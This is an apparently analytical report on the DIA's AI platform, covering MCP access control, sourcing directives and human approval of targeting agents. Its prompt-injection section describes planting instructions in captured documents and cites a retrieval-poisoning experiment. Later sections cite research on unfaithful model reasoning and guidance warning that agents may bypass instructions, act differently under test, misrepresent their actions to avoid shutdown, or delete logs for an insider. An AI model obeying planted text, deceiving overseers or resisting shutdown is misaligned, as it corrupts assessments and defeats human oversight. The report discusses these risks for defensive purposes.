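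The protocol's authorization rules cover the first two steps. The DIA has to build the rest, and step 3 works only if each record has a tag for its compartment. Without tags, the safe choice is to limit the whole database to people who have access to every compartment in it. The gateway can check earlier whether the analyst may use the server, but it can't determine which records a query will match.

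The server also needs a safe way to tell the database which analyst is making a request, using a credential separate from the analyst's token. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids forwarding the token itself, partly because the database's logs could then show the wrong source for the request.

Two features that are useful elsewhere could cause leaks on a classified network. When a token doesn't give enough access, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that the server's error message name the missing permission. If the DIA named its permissions after compartments, the message could reveal to the analyst that Birch exists, which may itself be secret. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the July 2026 version also lets a server label some results "public", including documents it offers as resources. Shared software such as a gateway may then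 store those results and reuse them for other users. A Birch document with that label could reach the analyst without the server checking her access.

Information can leak in the other direction too. A colleague with access to both compartments asks the same question, and the model reads the Birch report, then searches an ordinary shipyard database for "submarine propeller repair". The database's log now contains a strong hint of what the Birch report revealed, and the database's administrators may not have access to Birch. The NSA's advice to match tools to data classification zones would help. Once a conversation has included Birch material, the host could restrict it to servers approved for Birch.

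Even if all of this works, the first analyst gets a worse answer and doesn't know it. Compartments have always had this drawback, but it may be easier to forget when one tool appears to search everything.

### What would zero trust add?

Kinney listed zero trust as work still to do, according to DefenseScoop. Zero trust means checking every request, even one from inside the network. In the submarine case, the server would check the analyst's token even though the request came from the DIA's own gateway over JWICS.

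MCP suits zero trust fairly well because its authorization rules require a token with every HTTP request. Short-lived tokens and narrow permissions would limit what an intruder could do with a stolen token. But zero trust doesn't prevent harmful requests that are properly authorized. If a hostile document misleads the model, the requests that follow still carry a real analyst's identity and permissions, so they pass every check.

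### Hostile text in collected documents

Prompt injection means putting text where a language model will read it and treat it as an instruction. A model receives both its instructions and the documents it is working on as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. At most organisations, the hard part for an attacker is getting hostile text into the files, but an intelligence agency collects its adversaries' documents on purpose. An Arvenian officer who expects US forces to capture a laptop could leave a file on it with instructions for any AI system to disregard reports about a certain missile unit.

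An attacker may need to plant only a small amount of text. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an experiment called PoisonedRAG, in which researchers added five malicious texts per target question to a collection of millions of documents. The attack succeeded 90% of the time. A real adversary would have to guess what DIA analysts will ask, though some questions, such as where a missile unit is, are easy to guess. The analysts might also notice that other sources disagree.

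On JWICS, an adversary would have trouble using an injected instruction to get secrets out. The instruction could still distort an assessment, or lead an agent to copy restricted material into a folder that more people can open. The NSA recommends treating every tool's output as untrusted and inspecting it for hidden instructions before passing it on. It also cautions that the products for doing this are at an early stage.

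Limiting what the tools can do is more dependable than spotting every malicious instruction. If a server has a read-only connection to a database, no instruction in a document can make it delete a record. The DIA could also stop an agent from using tools that write or send anything once it has opened a document from an untrusted source. This would make agents less useful for the agency's open-source and captured-document work, where almost every source is untrusted.

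### What have MCP's maintainers fixed?

No direct public reply from the maintainers to the NSA has turned up. The July 2026 version can't be one either, because they froze its draft on 21 May, the day after the NSA released its sheet. It does deal with some of the same complaints, though:

- The NSA objected that MCP often expects servers to start actions on the client's side. A server may now put a question to the user only while it is handling a request from the client, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers.
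- Clients must now check which system issued an authorization response, if the response identifies it, and may not reuse their credentials with a different one.
- The maintainers are phasing out the self-registration method behind the most common flaws that Zhou and colleagues found.
- Standard labels now let engineers trace one request across several systems. MCP's own logging feature is on its way out, and the maintainers recommend the separate OpenTelemetry standard for structured logs.

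Because the protocol no longer uses sessions, an attacker can't steal a session ID. But a server that needs to keep information between requests now issues a "handle", such as a workflow number. If the server doesn't check who the handle belongs to, anyone who guesses the number can open another user's work. The Model Context Protocol guidance therefore bars developers from accepting a handle as proof of identity.

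The closest thing to a defence of the maintainers' approach is *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, on the website of the foundation that hosts MCP. In it, Tabata (2026) argues that the new authorization rules apply long-established practice, so organisations can extend their existing identity systems. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* instead describes the overhaul as shifting critical security duties from the protocol to developers and operators.

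The DIA can use familiar methods to verify who is making a request, but authorization is still optional in the July version, and the protocol doesn't determine which records an analyst may read. The agency hasn't published how its own MCP servers handle either.

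## Can an analyst trace where an answer came from?

Kinney told the Bethesda audience that the DIA must be able to explain where information came from and "how the model derived to the answers that it got". He called the second the "black box problem" and said it had "given us pause" over certain products that he didn't name, GovCIO Media & Research reported. A language model calculates its answers using billions of numbers that its developers set by training, not by writing rules, so nobody can look up the reason for an answer the way they could check a formula in a spreadsheet.

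A well-built platform could show an analyst which documents the model received. Someone would still have to check whether those documents support the answer, and it is probably not yet possible to explain fully how the model produced it. The directives that Kinney cited don't require such an explanation, because they apply to the analyst's finished report and not to the model.

### What do the directives require?

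Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs) are orders from the Director of National Intelligence to all the intelligence agencies. The first one Kinney cited, ICD 203, is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It includes nine standards of "tradecraft", the profession's word for sound working methods. These matter most for AI:

- **Source quality.** A report should identify the sources and methods behind its judgements. It should also describe what affects their credibility, such as a source's access and motives, the age of the information and the chance of deception.
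- **Uncertainty.** A report should give the likelihood of an event and the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement, and explain what makes them uncertain.
- **Evidence and judgement.** Readers should be able to tell what the intelligence shows from what the analyst assumes or concludes. If an argument hangs on an assumption, the analyst should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong.

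For likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

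A report also can't put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because "high confidence" describes the basis for a judgement and "likely" describes an event. The DIA could easily instruct a model to follow both rules, but the reports would still mislead people if the events the model calls "likely" happened 30% of the time. The agency could check for this by comparing a few hundred of the model's past estimates with what happened.

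ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or "a specific aspect of analysis" depends on one. The endnote normally includes the source's originator, date and classification, and an identifier for finding it. If a reader who opens the source would not see why it is relevant, the text must explain its relevance. Analysts should also cite the most original source that has the information in a usable form. If ChatDIA summarises a report, the analyst should normally cite the report, not ChatDIA.

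ICD 206 applies only to certain types of product that an agency has reviewed and sent to outside readers. A chatbot's reply to a DIA analyst isn't such a product, so the sourcing rules start to matter when the analyst uses it in a report. If staff at a combatant command could question ChatDIA themselves, they might act on answers that no DIA analyst had reviewed. Those answers seem to fall outside ICD 206, although they would need good sourcing more than most answers do.

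### Are there newer rules for AI?

Neither directive mentions AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* dates ICD 206 to 22 January 2015. ICD 203 is from the same month, and the director approved it again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. The amendments to ICD 203 cover annual training for analysts and the official who hears complaints about biased analysis.

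ICS 206-01, a December 2024 standard, covers citing AI. Federal News Network reported that it applies to classification models as well as generative AI. According to a guide by Pangea Research, analysts must give enough detail for a reader to judge the tool's contribution, such as the model version, the prompt and the accuracy rate. But the standard is about public and commercial information, so it doesn't cover how to cite an AI tool that has summarised classified reports, which is the usual case for ChatDIA.

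The most relevant text is ICD 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed on 17 January 2025. It has several requirements that affect the DIA's platform:

- Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that staff can meet ICD 203 and ICD 206.
- Agencies must maintain "data traceability" between what goes into an AI system and what comes out, "to the maximum extent practicable".
- Staff remain responsible for analysis based on AI, and must be able to challenge, reject or replace its findings when appropriate.
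- AI systems must be auditable, and agencies must audit them periodically.
- People who receive data that AI produced or substantially influenced must be told so, perhaps by a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.

A later amendment only reflected the repeal of an order on diversity. ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes all three directives, with a notice that intelligence policies are being reviewed for compliance with "Executive direction". No public replacement for any of them has turned up.

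Congress may make the standards harder to change. Section 603 of the Senate's intelligence bill would write ICD 203 into law, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill's text would require most reports that draw on all types of intelligence to include a section explaining their sourcing, uncertainties, assumptions and alternatives. Reports of under 300 words, which could include many chatbot-assisted updates, would be exempt, as would reports for the President's Daily Brief.

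Other sections of the bill order a review of how agencies label AI-generated intelligence and require labels on AI outputs used in lethal targeting. The 8 December version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains an intelligence authorization act, so some of these provisions could become law as part of the defence bill.

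### Must the model explain itself?

According to GovCIO Media & Research, Kinney reads the two directives as clearly requiring that an AI model be able to explain its answers. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and Kinney may have put it more carefully, but the paraphrase goes further than the texts do. ICD 203 requires analysts to be aware of "their own assumptions and reasoning" and to support their judgements with evidence and argument. An analyst could do all of that even if the first idea came from a chatbot or a colleague.

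The word "methodologies" best supports Kinney's reading, since ODNI expects reports to describe the quality of their methods as well as their sources. If an analyst relied on a model to count missile launchers in 5,000 photographs, the model would be part of the method, and readers would need to know about it. But a tested error rate would probably meet that need better than an account of the model's inner calculations, and analysts have long used instruments they couldn't explain in detail.

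ICD 505 supports a weaker version of his claim. If a tool gives an answer with no sources, the analyst has to redo the research to comply with ICD 206, so the DIA has good reason to reject the tool. But the traceability rule concerns data and has an exception for what isn't practicable. The DIA's release of ChatDIA fits this weaker reading, because ChatDIA is built on a language model and so has the black box problem too.

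An "explainable" platform may show which document it used, show that the document supports the claim, or show what computation produced the answer. A supplier whose product does only the first can honestly call it "explainable", and a buyer may think it does all three.

### A real report, cited for too much

RAG, the platform's document search, makes it fairly easy to show which documents were available to the model, because the platform can log every passage it supplied and link each citation to the original. The log doesn't prove that the model relied on a passage, because the model might take a fact from its training and cite whichever passage looks closest.

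The link also doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. Suppose a fictional report from Arvenia reads:

> A dockworker at Port Selm heard in June that two missile boats might start sea trials in the autumn.

An analyst asks about Arvenia's navy, and the platform answers:

> Arvenia will deploy two missile boats from Port Selm this autumn. [4]

Endnote 4 links to a real report with the right port, number of boats and season, so the citation would pass software that checks only whether the cited document exists. But the answer omits that the dockworker was repeating what someone else said, so it fails to describe the quality of the source. It also removes the uncertainty by changing "might" to "will", and it calls sea trials a deployment, a judgement found in none of the example's sources.

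A version closer to the standards would be:

> Two missile boats at Port Selm may begin sea trials this autumn, according to a dockworker who heard this second-hand in June. [4] We judge that they are unlikely to deploy this year, because earlier boats of this type needed at least six months of trials. [5]

The first sentence gives the evidence and its weakness. The second is openly a judgement, and a reader who disagrees can question the assumption that these boats will take as long as the earlier ones.

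The original mistake could spread if another office's AI tool summarised the DIA's report. "Will deploy" would then have two citations, which might look like two sources agreeing, although both come from one dockworker. ICD 206's rule about citing the most original source should prevent this, provided somebody traces the citations back to the dockworker.

### How often do citations fail?

Studies of commercial AI products suggest that this kind of mistake has been common. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. About 75% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to, but only about 52% of the sentences were fully supported by citations, partly because some that needed a citation had none.

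In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 800 medical questions. They used another AI system to check whether each statement was supported by its cited source, and its judgments matched the consensus of a group of doctors 88% of the time. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

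All these products are old by late-2026 standards, and newer models may well cite more accurately. The DIA's documents also differ from the open web. Their formal identifiers and markings should help, but the documents are full of careful hedges, such as "might" and "second-hand", that are easy to lose in a summary. The results give the agency good reason to run its own test, but ChatDIA's error rate could be quite different.

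Bad citations, like missed passages, add up over a long report. If 95% of citations are sound and errors are independent, a report with 20 citations has about a 36% chance of containing no bad ones. The DIA could use a second model to compare each claim with its cited passage and flag doubtful claims for a person to review. At the accuracy Wu and colleagues measured, this would be a useful filter, but a person would still need to read the reports that passed.

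### Can a model's stated reasoning be trusted?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The written steps may leave out what actually changed the answer, so an analyst who reads them may still not know how the model reached it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once normally and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint also tended to be longer than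 those that mentioned it, so an analyst can't assume that a more detailed explanation is more reliable.

The experiment's percentages may not hold for harder tasks. A model can use a hint on a multiple-choice question without working through any steps, but on a task that requires them, it may have to write down more of the reasoning its answer depends on. The two models are also well behind the current ones, so the percentages may not apply to whatever model the DIA uses.

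Still, a similar problem can arise in intelligence work. An analyst who types "Confirm that Arvenia is preparing for war" has given the model a hint. The model might agree, cite four reports and never mention the wording of the question. Under ICD 203, analysts should be alert to the influence of existing positions, but the model's stated reasoning wouldn't show it.

DIA staff can test what drove an answer by asking the same question in neutral and opposite wordings, or by removing the main cited report and asking again. If the answer stays the same without the report, it may not have depended on that report. The result isn't conclusive, because another report could contain the same fact, but it is better evidence than the model's own explanation.

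Researchers can also study the calculations inside a model directly. This may one day explain its answers more fully, but a commander couldn't learn from a map of thousands of internal features whether the dockworker was right.

### Aren't human analysts black boxes too?

People are often wrong about why they reached a judgement. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

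Defenders of AI tools can fairly ask why a model should be held to a stricter standard than an analyst. The directives largely avoid the question of where an analyst's idea came from by requiring analysts to set out an argument that a colleague can check. If the sources are sound and the conclusion follows from them, the idea's origin matters much less. The same approach can work for a model's draft.

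Models are easier to examine than analysts in one way, because the DIA can ask a model the same question 500 times with small changes, whereas an analyst would remember the first attempt.

A model can't be held responsible for a report the way an analyst can. A senior policymaker can question the analyst, who can lose a job or a reputation over the report. When ODNI released an ethics framework for AI in 2020, one official said a briefer could never answer "that's kind of what the algorithm is telling us", according to C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020). ICD 505 also keeps staff accountable. An analyst's blind spot affects a few reports, but the same blind spot in a popular model could affect hundreds, and colleagues who used the model to check each other's work would probably miss the same thing.

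### What can review repair?

A reviewer who opens endnote 4 can correct the missile boat claim in a couple of minutes. Review works well on mistakes like this, when everything needed to find them is on the page or one click away. It can also catch a missing source description or a judgement presented as fact.

Tracing an answer to its sources is a poor way to find what is missing, such as a report that the search didn't return. *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* (Collins, 2026) describes a related problem raised by Suitor, an engineer at the AI vendor Legion Intelligence. An analyst may paste the body of a report into an AI tool without the notes on its origin and limitations, and the reviewer won't know what the analyst left out. Suitor wants the work to come with a record that includes what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected. His company has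 a commercial interest in such systems, but the proposal is sensible, and the DIA's gateway could collect much of the record automatically.

Reviewers also run out of time. At the wartime pace of 1,000 targets a day that Stanley described, five minutes of source-checking per target would take about 83 hours of work each day, more than ten people could do in eight-hour shifts without a break. A commander in a hurry may be tempted to skip the checks.

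In a crisis, ODNI lets an agency send out a report without full sourcing, as long as it reissues the report with the sources within 30 days. This preserves the record but doesn't help with decisions made before the sources arrive. For urgent work, the DIA would need to know in advance how often its tools' answers go beyond their sources.

ICD 203 requires every agency to run a programme that evaluates its reports against the analytic standards. The DIA could include a sample of AI-assisted reports in its programme, have reviewers open every cited passage, and compare the results with those for reports that analysts wrote without AI. It would first need to know which reports used AI, and the labels that ICD 505 requires should help.

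## What would agents be allowed to do without a person's approval?

Kinney said in Tampa that what an agent may do without approval depends largely on whether the action is reversible. An agent could do some lower-risk work while a person watches, but a person would always have to approve irreversible actions such as firing weapons. The DIA hasn't published permissions for particular agents based on this rule, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons probably doesn't cover most of the agents the DIA wants to build. Kinney's rule works well for a single action but less well when several agents each take a small, reversible step towards a strike.

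### From one agent to a whole staff

The order of Kinney's plan is clearer than its dates. After connecting the data, he hoped to build agents by about August 2027, first for older data and then for particular missions. DefenseScoop reports that the focus between 2028 and 2031 will be on agents working with other agents. But Kinney included "building agents and then agents-with-agents" in his remark about the next year, so he may expect the first experiments with groups of agents well before 2028.

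Kinney also told the Bethesda audience that analysts would one day build their own agents, AFCEA reported. The DIA's workforce of 16,500 might build thousands, too many for its specialists to check by hand, so software would have to enforce the limits.

His example of agents exchanging messages inside a combatant command also included "fires agents potentially". In the military, "fires" means attacks with artillery, missiles and similar weapons, so a mistake in this work can kill someone.

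Suppose a missile unit leaves its base in fictional Arvenia. The collection agent detects the empty base in a new satellite image and alerts the operations agent, which requests coverage of the two roads out. The logistics agent checks whether a nearby ship has enough fuel to stay within range. The planning agent drafts two options for the commander, and the communications agent confirms that the ship can receive orders.

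Officers already do this work through calls, emails and meetings. Agents might do it in minutes, giving the commander more time to decide. But the agents would also make several choices that no officer had considered, such as which roads to watch and which ship to include.

### When is it enough for a person to watch?

A human in the loop must approve each action before the agent takes it. A human on the loop supervises and can intervene, but the agent acts without waiting for approval. The difference matters most when the person is busy, asleep or cut off from the network, because an agent that needs approval then stops while a supervised one carries on.

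Kinney said some mission areas could "accept a bit more risk" and have a human on the loop. He said "more irreversible" ones, such as fires, would always have a human in the loop, even as the technology improved. He offered this as his own view and didn't say where most intelligence work would fall.

Supervision is enough when an agent summarises a report, because an analyst can delete a wrong summary and go back to the original. But the DIA can't take back a summary once an ally has read it. The agency could therefore let an agent write summaries without a person's approval, but not send them.

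Retasking a sensor is only partly reversible. An operator can cancel the order but can't recover the images a satellite missed in the meantime. Diverting a surveillance aircraft may also show an adversary what the command is interested in. A workable rule might let an agent fill unused sensor time on its own but require approval before it displaces another office's request.

Recommending a target looks reversible, because an officer can reject the recommendation. If the DIA applied Kinney's rule to each action separately, the agent could recommend targets under supervision, and only the strike would need approval. Much would then depend on one officer's decision whether to approve the strike.

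### How a reversible step leads to an irreversible one

Suppose an intercepted message indicates that trucks at an Arvenian warehouse "may" belong to a missile unit. The first agent summarises the message and leaves out "may". A second agent reads the summary, treats the link to the missile unit as confirmed, and moves a drone elsewhere to look for launchers, so nobody sees the civilian workers who arrive the next morning. A third agent recommends the warehouse as a target, citing the summary and a clear photograph of the trucks. The officer has two minutes to decide, sees two sources that seem to agree, and approves the strike.

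This meets Kinney's rule, since a person approved the only plainly irreversible action. An analyst could have corrected the summary at any time before the strike, and an operator could have sent the drone back. But the officer had no reason to ask for either, because the evidence on the screen looked complete.

The DIA could instead limit each agent according to the most serious action its output might lead to. The first agent could still summarise messages for background reading, but a person would have to check the original message before anyone used the summary to support a target. The officer should also be able to see what the agents didn't look at, including the hours when the drone was elsewhere.

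*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Weapons rules would then apply to the earlier steps too, which would deal with the warehouse problem directly. But it is difficult to decide where the chain begins. Analysts might use the same summarising agent for many harmless purposes, and testing it to weapons standards after every update would make it very slow to improve.

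### Can people keep up?

Stanley, by contrast, said in Bethesda that "automation is the only way forward" because analysts can't keep up with wartime targeting by hand, GovCIO Media & Research reported.

Requiring a person at every step could make strikes less careful as well as slower. Information about a target goes out of date, perhaps because a headquarters moves or a family moves into an empty building. If forces are striking hundreds of targets a day and analysts can recheck only a few dozen, commanders must either skip the other targets or strike them on old information. Agents could recheck the buildings that analysts don't get to.

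Adversaries may also accept fewer limits. Schogol reported in Task & Purpose, a military news site, that retired US general Ross Coffman believes China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are aiming to replace humans with AI. If an adversary's weapons react in seconds, a force could lose while waiting for a person's approval.

Stanley's figures are weaker than his argument. A total of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 342 a day. At most 12 of those days could have exceeded 1,000 targets, and that would leave fewer than 1,000 for the other 26 days combined.

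His comparison with Army doctrine is also uneven because it sets one cell's capacity against what appears to be the whole operation's total. If each cell handled the 13 or 14 targets a day that the Army teaches, about 25 cells could handle 342 in a day without AI. Neither account of the panel gives the number of cells or people, so the figures don't show how much AI increased each cell's output.

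Even the lower average supports his main point. Rechecking 342 targets a day would be a lot of work for analysts, and targets that forces haven't struck yet need updating too.

The argument is weaker where it takes the number of targets as given. Stanley credits digital tools with making the higher pace possible, so the volume is partly a result of automation as well as a reason for more of it. Commanders in an offensive campaign can strike fewer targets if their staff can't check them all, but they have much less choice when defending a base against incoming missiles.

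Stanley and Kinney may disagree less than this suggests. Stanley was talking about keeping target information current, and his published remarks don't call for an agent to fire a weapon by itself. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgement remained central to targeting in Epic Fury, although AI changed how people exercised it. An agency could automate the updates and keep a person in charge of each strike, but that person would need enough time and information to disagree with the agents.

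### What do the Pentagon's weapons rules require?

The main public rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued the first version in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" and has no general requirement for a human in the loop.

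It divides weapons by what the operator does:

- A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a type of autonomous weapon that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage. This is the closest match to a human on the loop.

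Kinney's rule is therefore stricter than the directive, which lets some weapons fire while a person only supervises. A ship's defences against a large missile attack are an obvious example, since nobody could approve each shot in time. If Kinney meant "always" literally, he would need an exception for them, though he was probably thinking of planned strikes.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before use. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, limits attacks to the time and area that commanders intend, and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do some supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against equipment such as missiles and drones. The deputy secretary of defense can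 waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that aren't weapon systems. An agent that summarises reports or retasks a satellite is almost certainly outside it. It's less clear whether the directive covers an agent that recommends targets, because semi-autonomous weapons include those that cue possible targets to an operator. The directive might cover such an agent if it were part of a weapon system, but probably not if it only sent recommendations from an intelligence network. If the agent counted as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the testing rules would apply but not the senior review.

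These rules may have changed. The June 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year. No public report of an update had turned up by early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the update without announcing it.

The same memorandum ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems, with the same deadline. That policy could matter more to the DIA because it wouldn't be limited to weapons. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a system with a human on the loop could qualify.

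A week after the order to update the directive, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense, concerned that a rapid update could put US and allied personnel at risk. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce that risk if it sped up the use of new weapons, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours modest changes. It argues that tighter definitions would help because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons with each other and with newer ideas such as "agentic warfare".

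One expert told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch could reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise directives like this one without asking Congress. A Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

A separate change in targeting doctrine may conflict with Kinney's rule. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a company blog post about a June Bloomberg report, describes doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but hasn't released. According to the post, commanders would monitor strikes that AI initiates and could veto them, sometimes with only seconds to decide. A human would then be on the loop for the kind of action where Kinney wants one in the loop. The blog post is weak evidence, though, and the doctrine may describe a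 future possibility rather than what US forces do now.

### What do allied governments advise?

For agents that aren't weapons, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is more useful. Six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand wrote this guidance together, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. It sorts the risks into five categories:

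- **Privilege.** An agent has more access than it needs. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments.
- **Design and configuration.** The system is insecure from the start. For example, it may check an agent's permissions once at start-up and keep relying on the result after it should have checked again.
- **Behaviour.** The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. An agent with the goal of keeping a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
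- **Structural.** The connections between agents spread a failure. One agent may make up an answer, and others may accept it as true.
- **Accountability.** Several agents contribute to a mistake, and their scattered logs don't show which one caused it.

The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and to extend their access and independence in stages. Taken literally, the first recommendation would rule out almost everything on JWICS. The NSA, which like the DIA is part of the Pentagon, is one of the guidance's six authors. The DIA doesn't have to follow this general advice, and Kinney's plan departs from it. Starting with legacy data may limit the harm an agent can do, but old top-secret records are still sensitive.

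A lower-risk first project might be an agent that finds duplicate entries in an unclassified list of public reports and proposes deletions to a librarian. The guidance also suggests considering whether a repetitive task is needed at all, since dropping it may be less risky than giving it to an agent.

The guidance covers approvals in more detail than Kinney did. It says the people who design or run a system, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They should classify actions by potential impact and likelihood as well as reversibility, because reversibility alone can mislead. For example, sending colleagues a routine weather report is irreversible but harmless, while shutting down a command's network for ten minutes is reversible but could be disastrous during a battle.

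The guidance suggests that several agents approve moderately risky actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. At the DIA, agreement among agents would be a weak check if they had all read the same faulty summary.

The guidance closes by advising organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security methods and standards mature. Stanley would presumably reply that an adversary won't wait for that. The guidance and Stanley can both be right about different tasks, so the DIA has good reason to set limits for each action rather than one level of independence for a whole agent.

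### What if an agent goes beyond its instructions?

The six agencies warn that agents may bypass their instructions to achieve a goal. Agents may also behave differently during a test or, to avoid being shut down, misrepresent what they did. The guidance treats strategic deception as already observed in some AI systems, but it doesn't give rates for any of these failures. The DIA therefore has good reason to plan for them, but can't tell from the guidance how often they would happen with its own models and tasks.

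An agent can do similar damage by being too obedient. In another of the guidance's scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-updating agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider has no authority over the logs, but the agent has permission to change them, so it deletes them. Removing that permission would prevent the damage whether the agent had misunderstood, disobeyed or obeyed the wrong person.

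The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, plans to monitor its agents continuously after release. Michelle Aten, its chief AI officer, said in Tampa that if an agent behaved abnormally, staff would pull it "off the shelf", rework it and release it again, according to GovCIO Media & Research. Kinney said in Bethesda that the DIA still had to build up its ability to test and monitor agents.

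Withdrawing an agent stops further harm but doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If an agent has been dropping words such as "may" from its summaries for three weeks, staff also have to find every report and recommendation that used those summaries. They can do that only if the logs connect each output to the later work that relied on it.

Monitoring for unusual activity could miss inaccurate summaries. An agent that reads the usual files at the usual times and produces fluent summaries doesn't look abnormal, even if one summary in 50 is wrong. Staff would also need to compare a sample of its summaries with the original files.

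### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Approval is a safeguard only if the person can spot a bad recommendation and has time to reject it. The six agencies caution that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, so mistakes may go unnoticed. In a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, legal experts asked when and how often a person needs to be involved as AI speeds up lethal decisions.

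If one officer at a time reviewed Stanley's average of 342 targets a day, around the clock, the officer would have about four minutes for each target, or less than 90 seconds on a day with 1,000 targets. That could be enough time to confirm that a recommendation has the right form and two sources, but not to read the original message about the warehouse and check when the drone left. More reviewers would allow more time for each target, but they would need the right training and clearances.

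Other agencies already find it hard to keep a human in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the Department of Agriculture, called it "untenable" because of staff and budget cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let agents work without human oversight only if they had minimal access and the agency had strong network protections and risk management. His remarks are about office IT, where mistakes are usually less serious, but the DIA has a similar shortage of people after losing technical staff.

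The public accounts of Epic Fury in Stanley's talk don't include the number of AI-assisted recommendations that people rejected, or the number they approved and later found to be wrong. Even a rejection rate would be ambiguous. If officers rejected 1% of recommendations, the tools might have been very accurate, or the officers might have been approving almost anything.

Small error rates matter at this scale. If 1% of 13,000 recommendations were wrong and reviewers caught 90% of those, 13 bad recommendations would still get through. Both percentages are invented, but the Pentagon could measure the catch rate in training exercises. It could insert recommendations with known faults, such as a missing "may" or an outdated photograph, and count how many of them officers reject when given 30 seconds, two minutes or ten minutes for each. If the catch rate fell sharply at the shorter times, commanders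 would know how many targets a day their staff could review properly.
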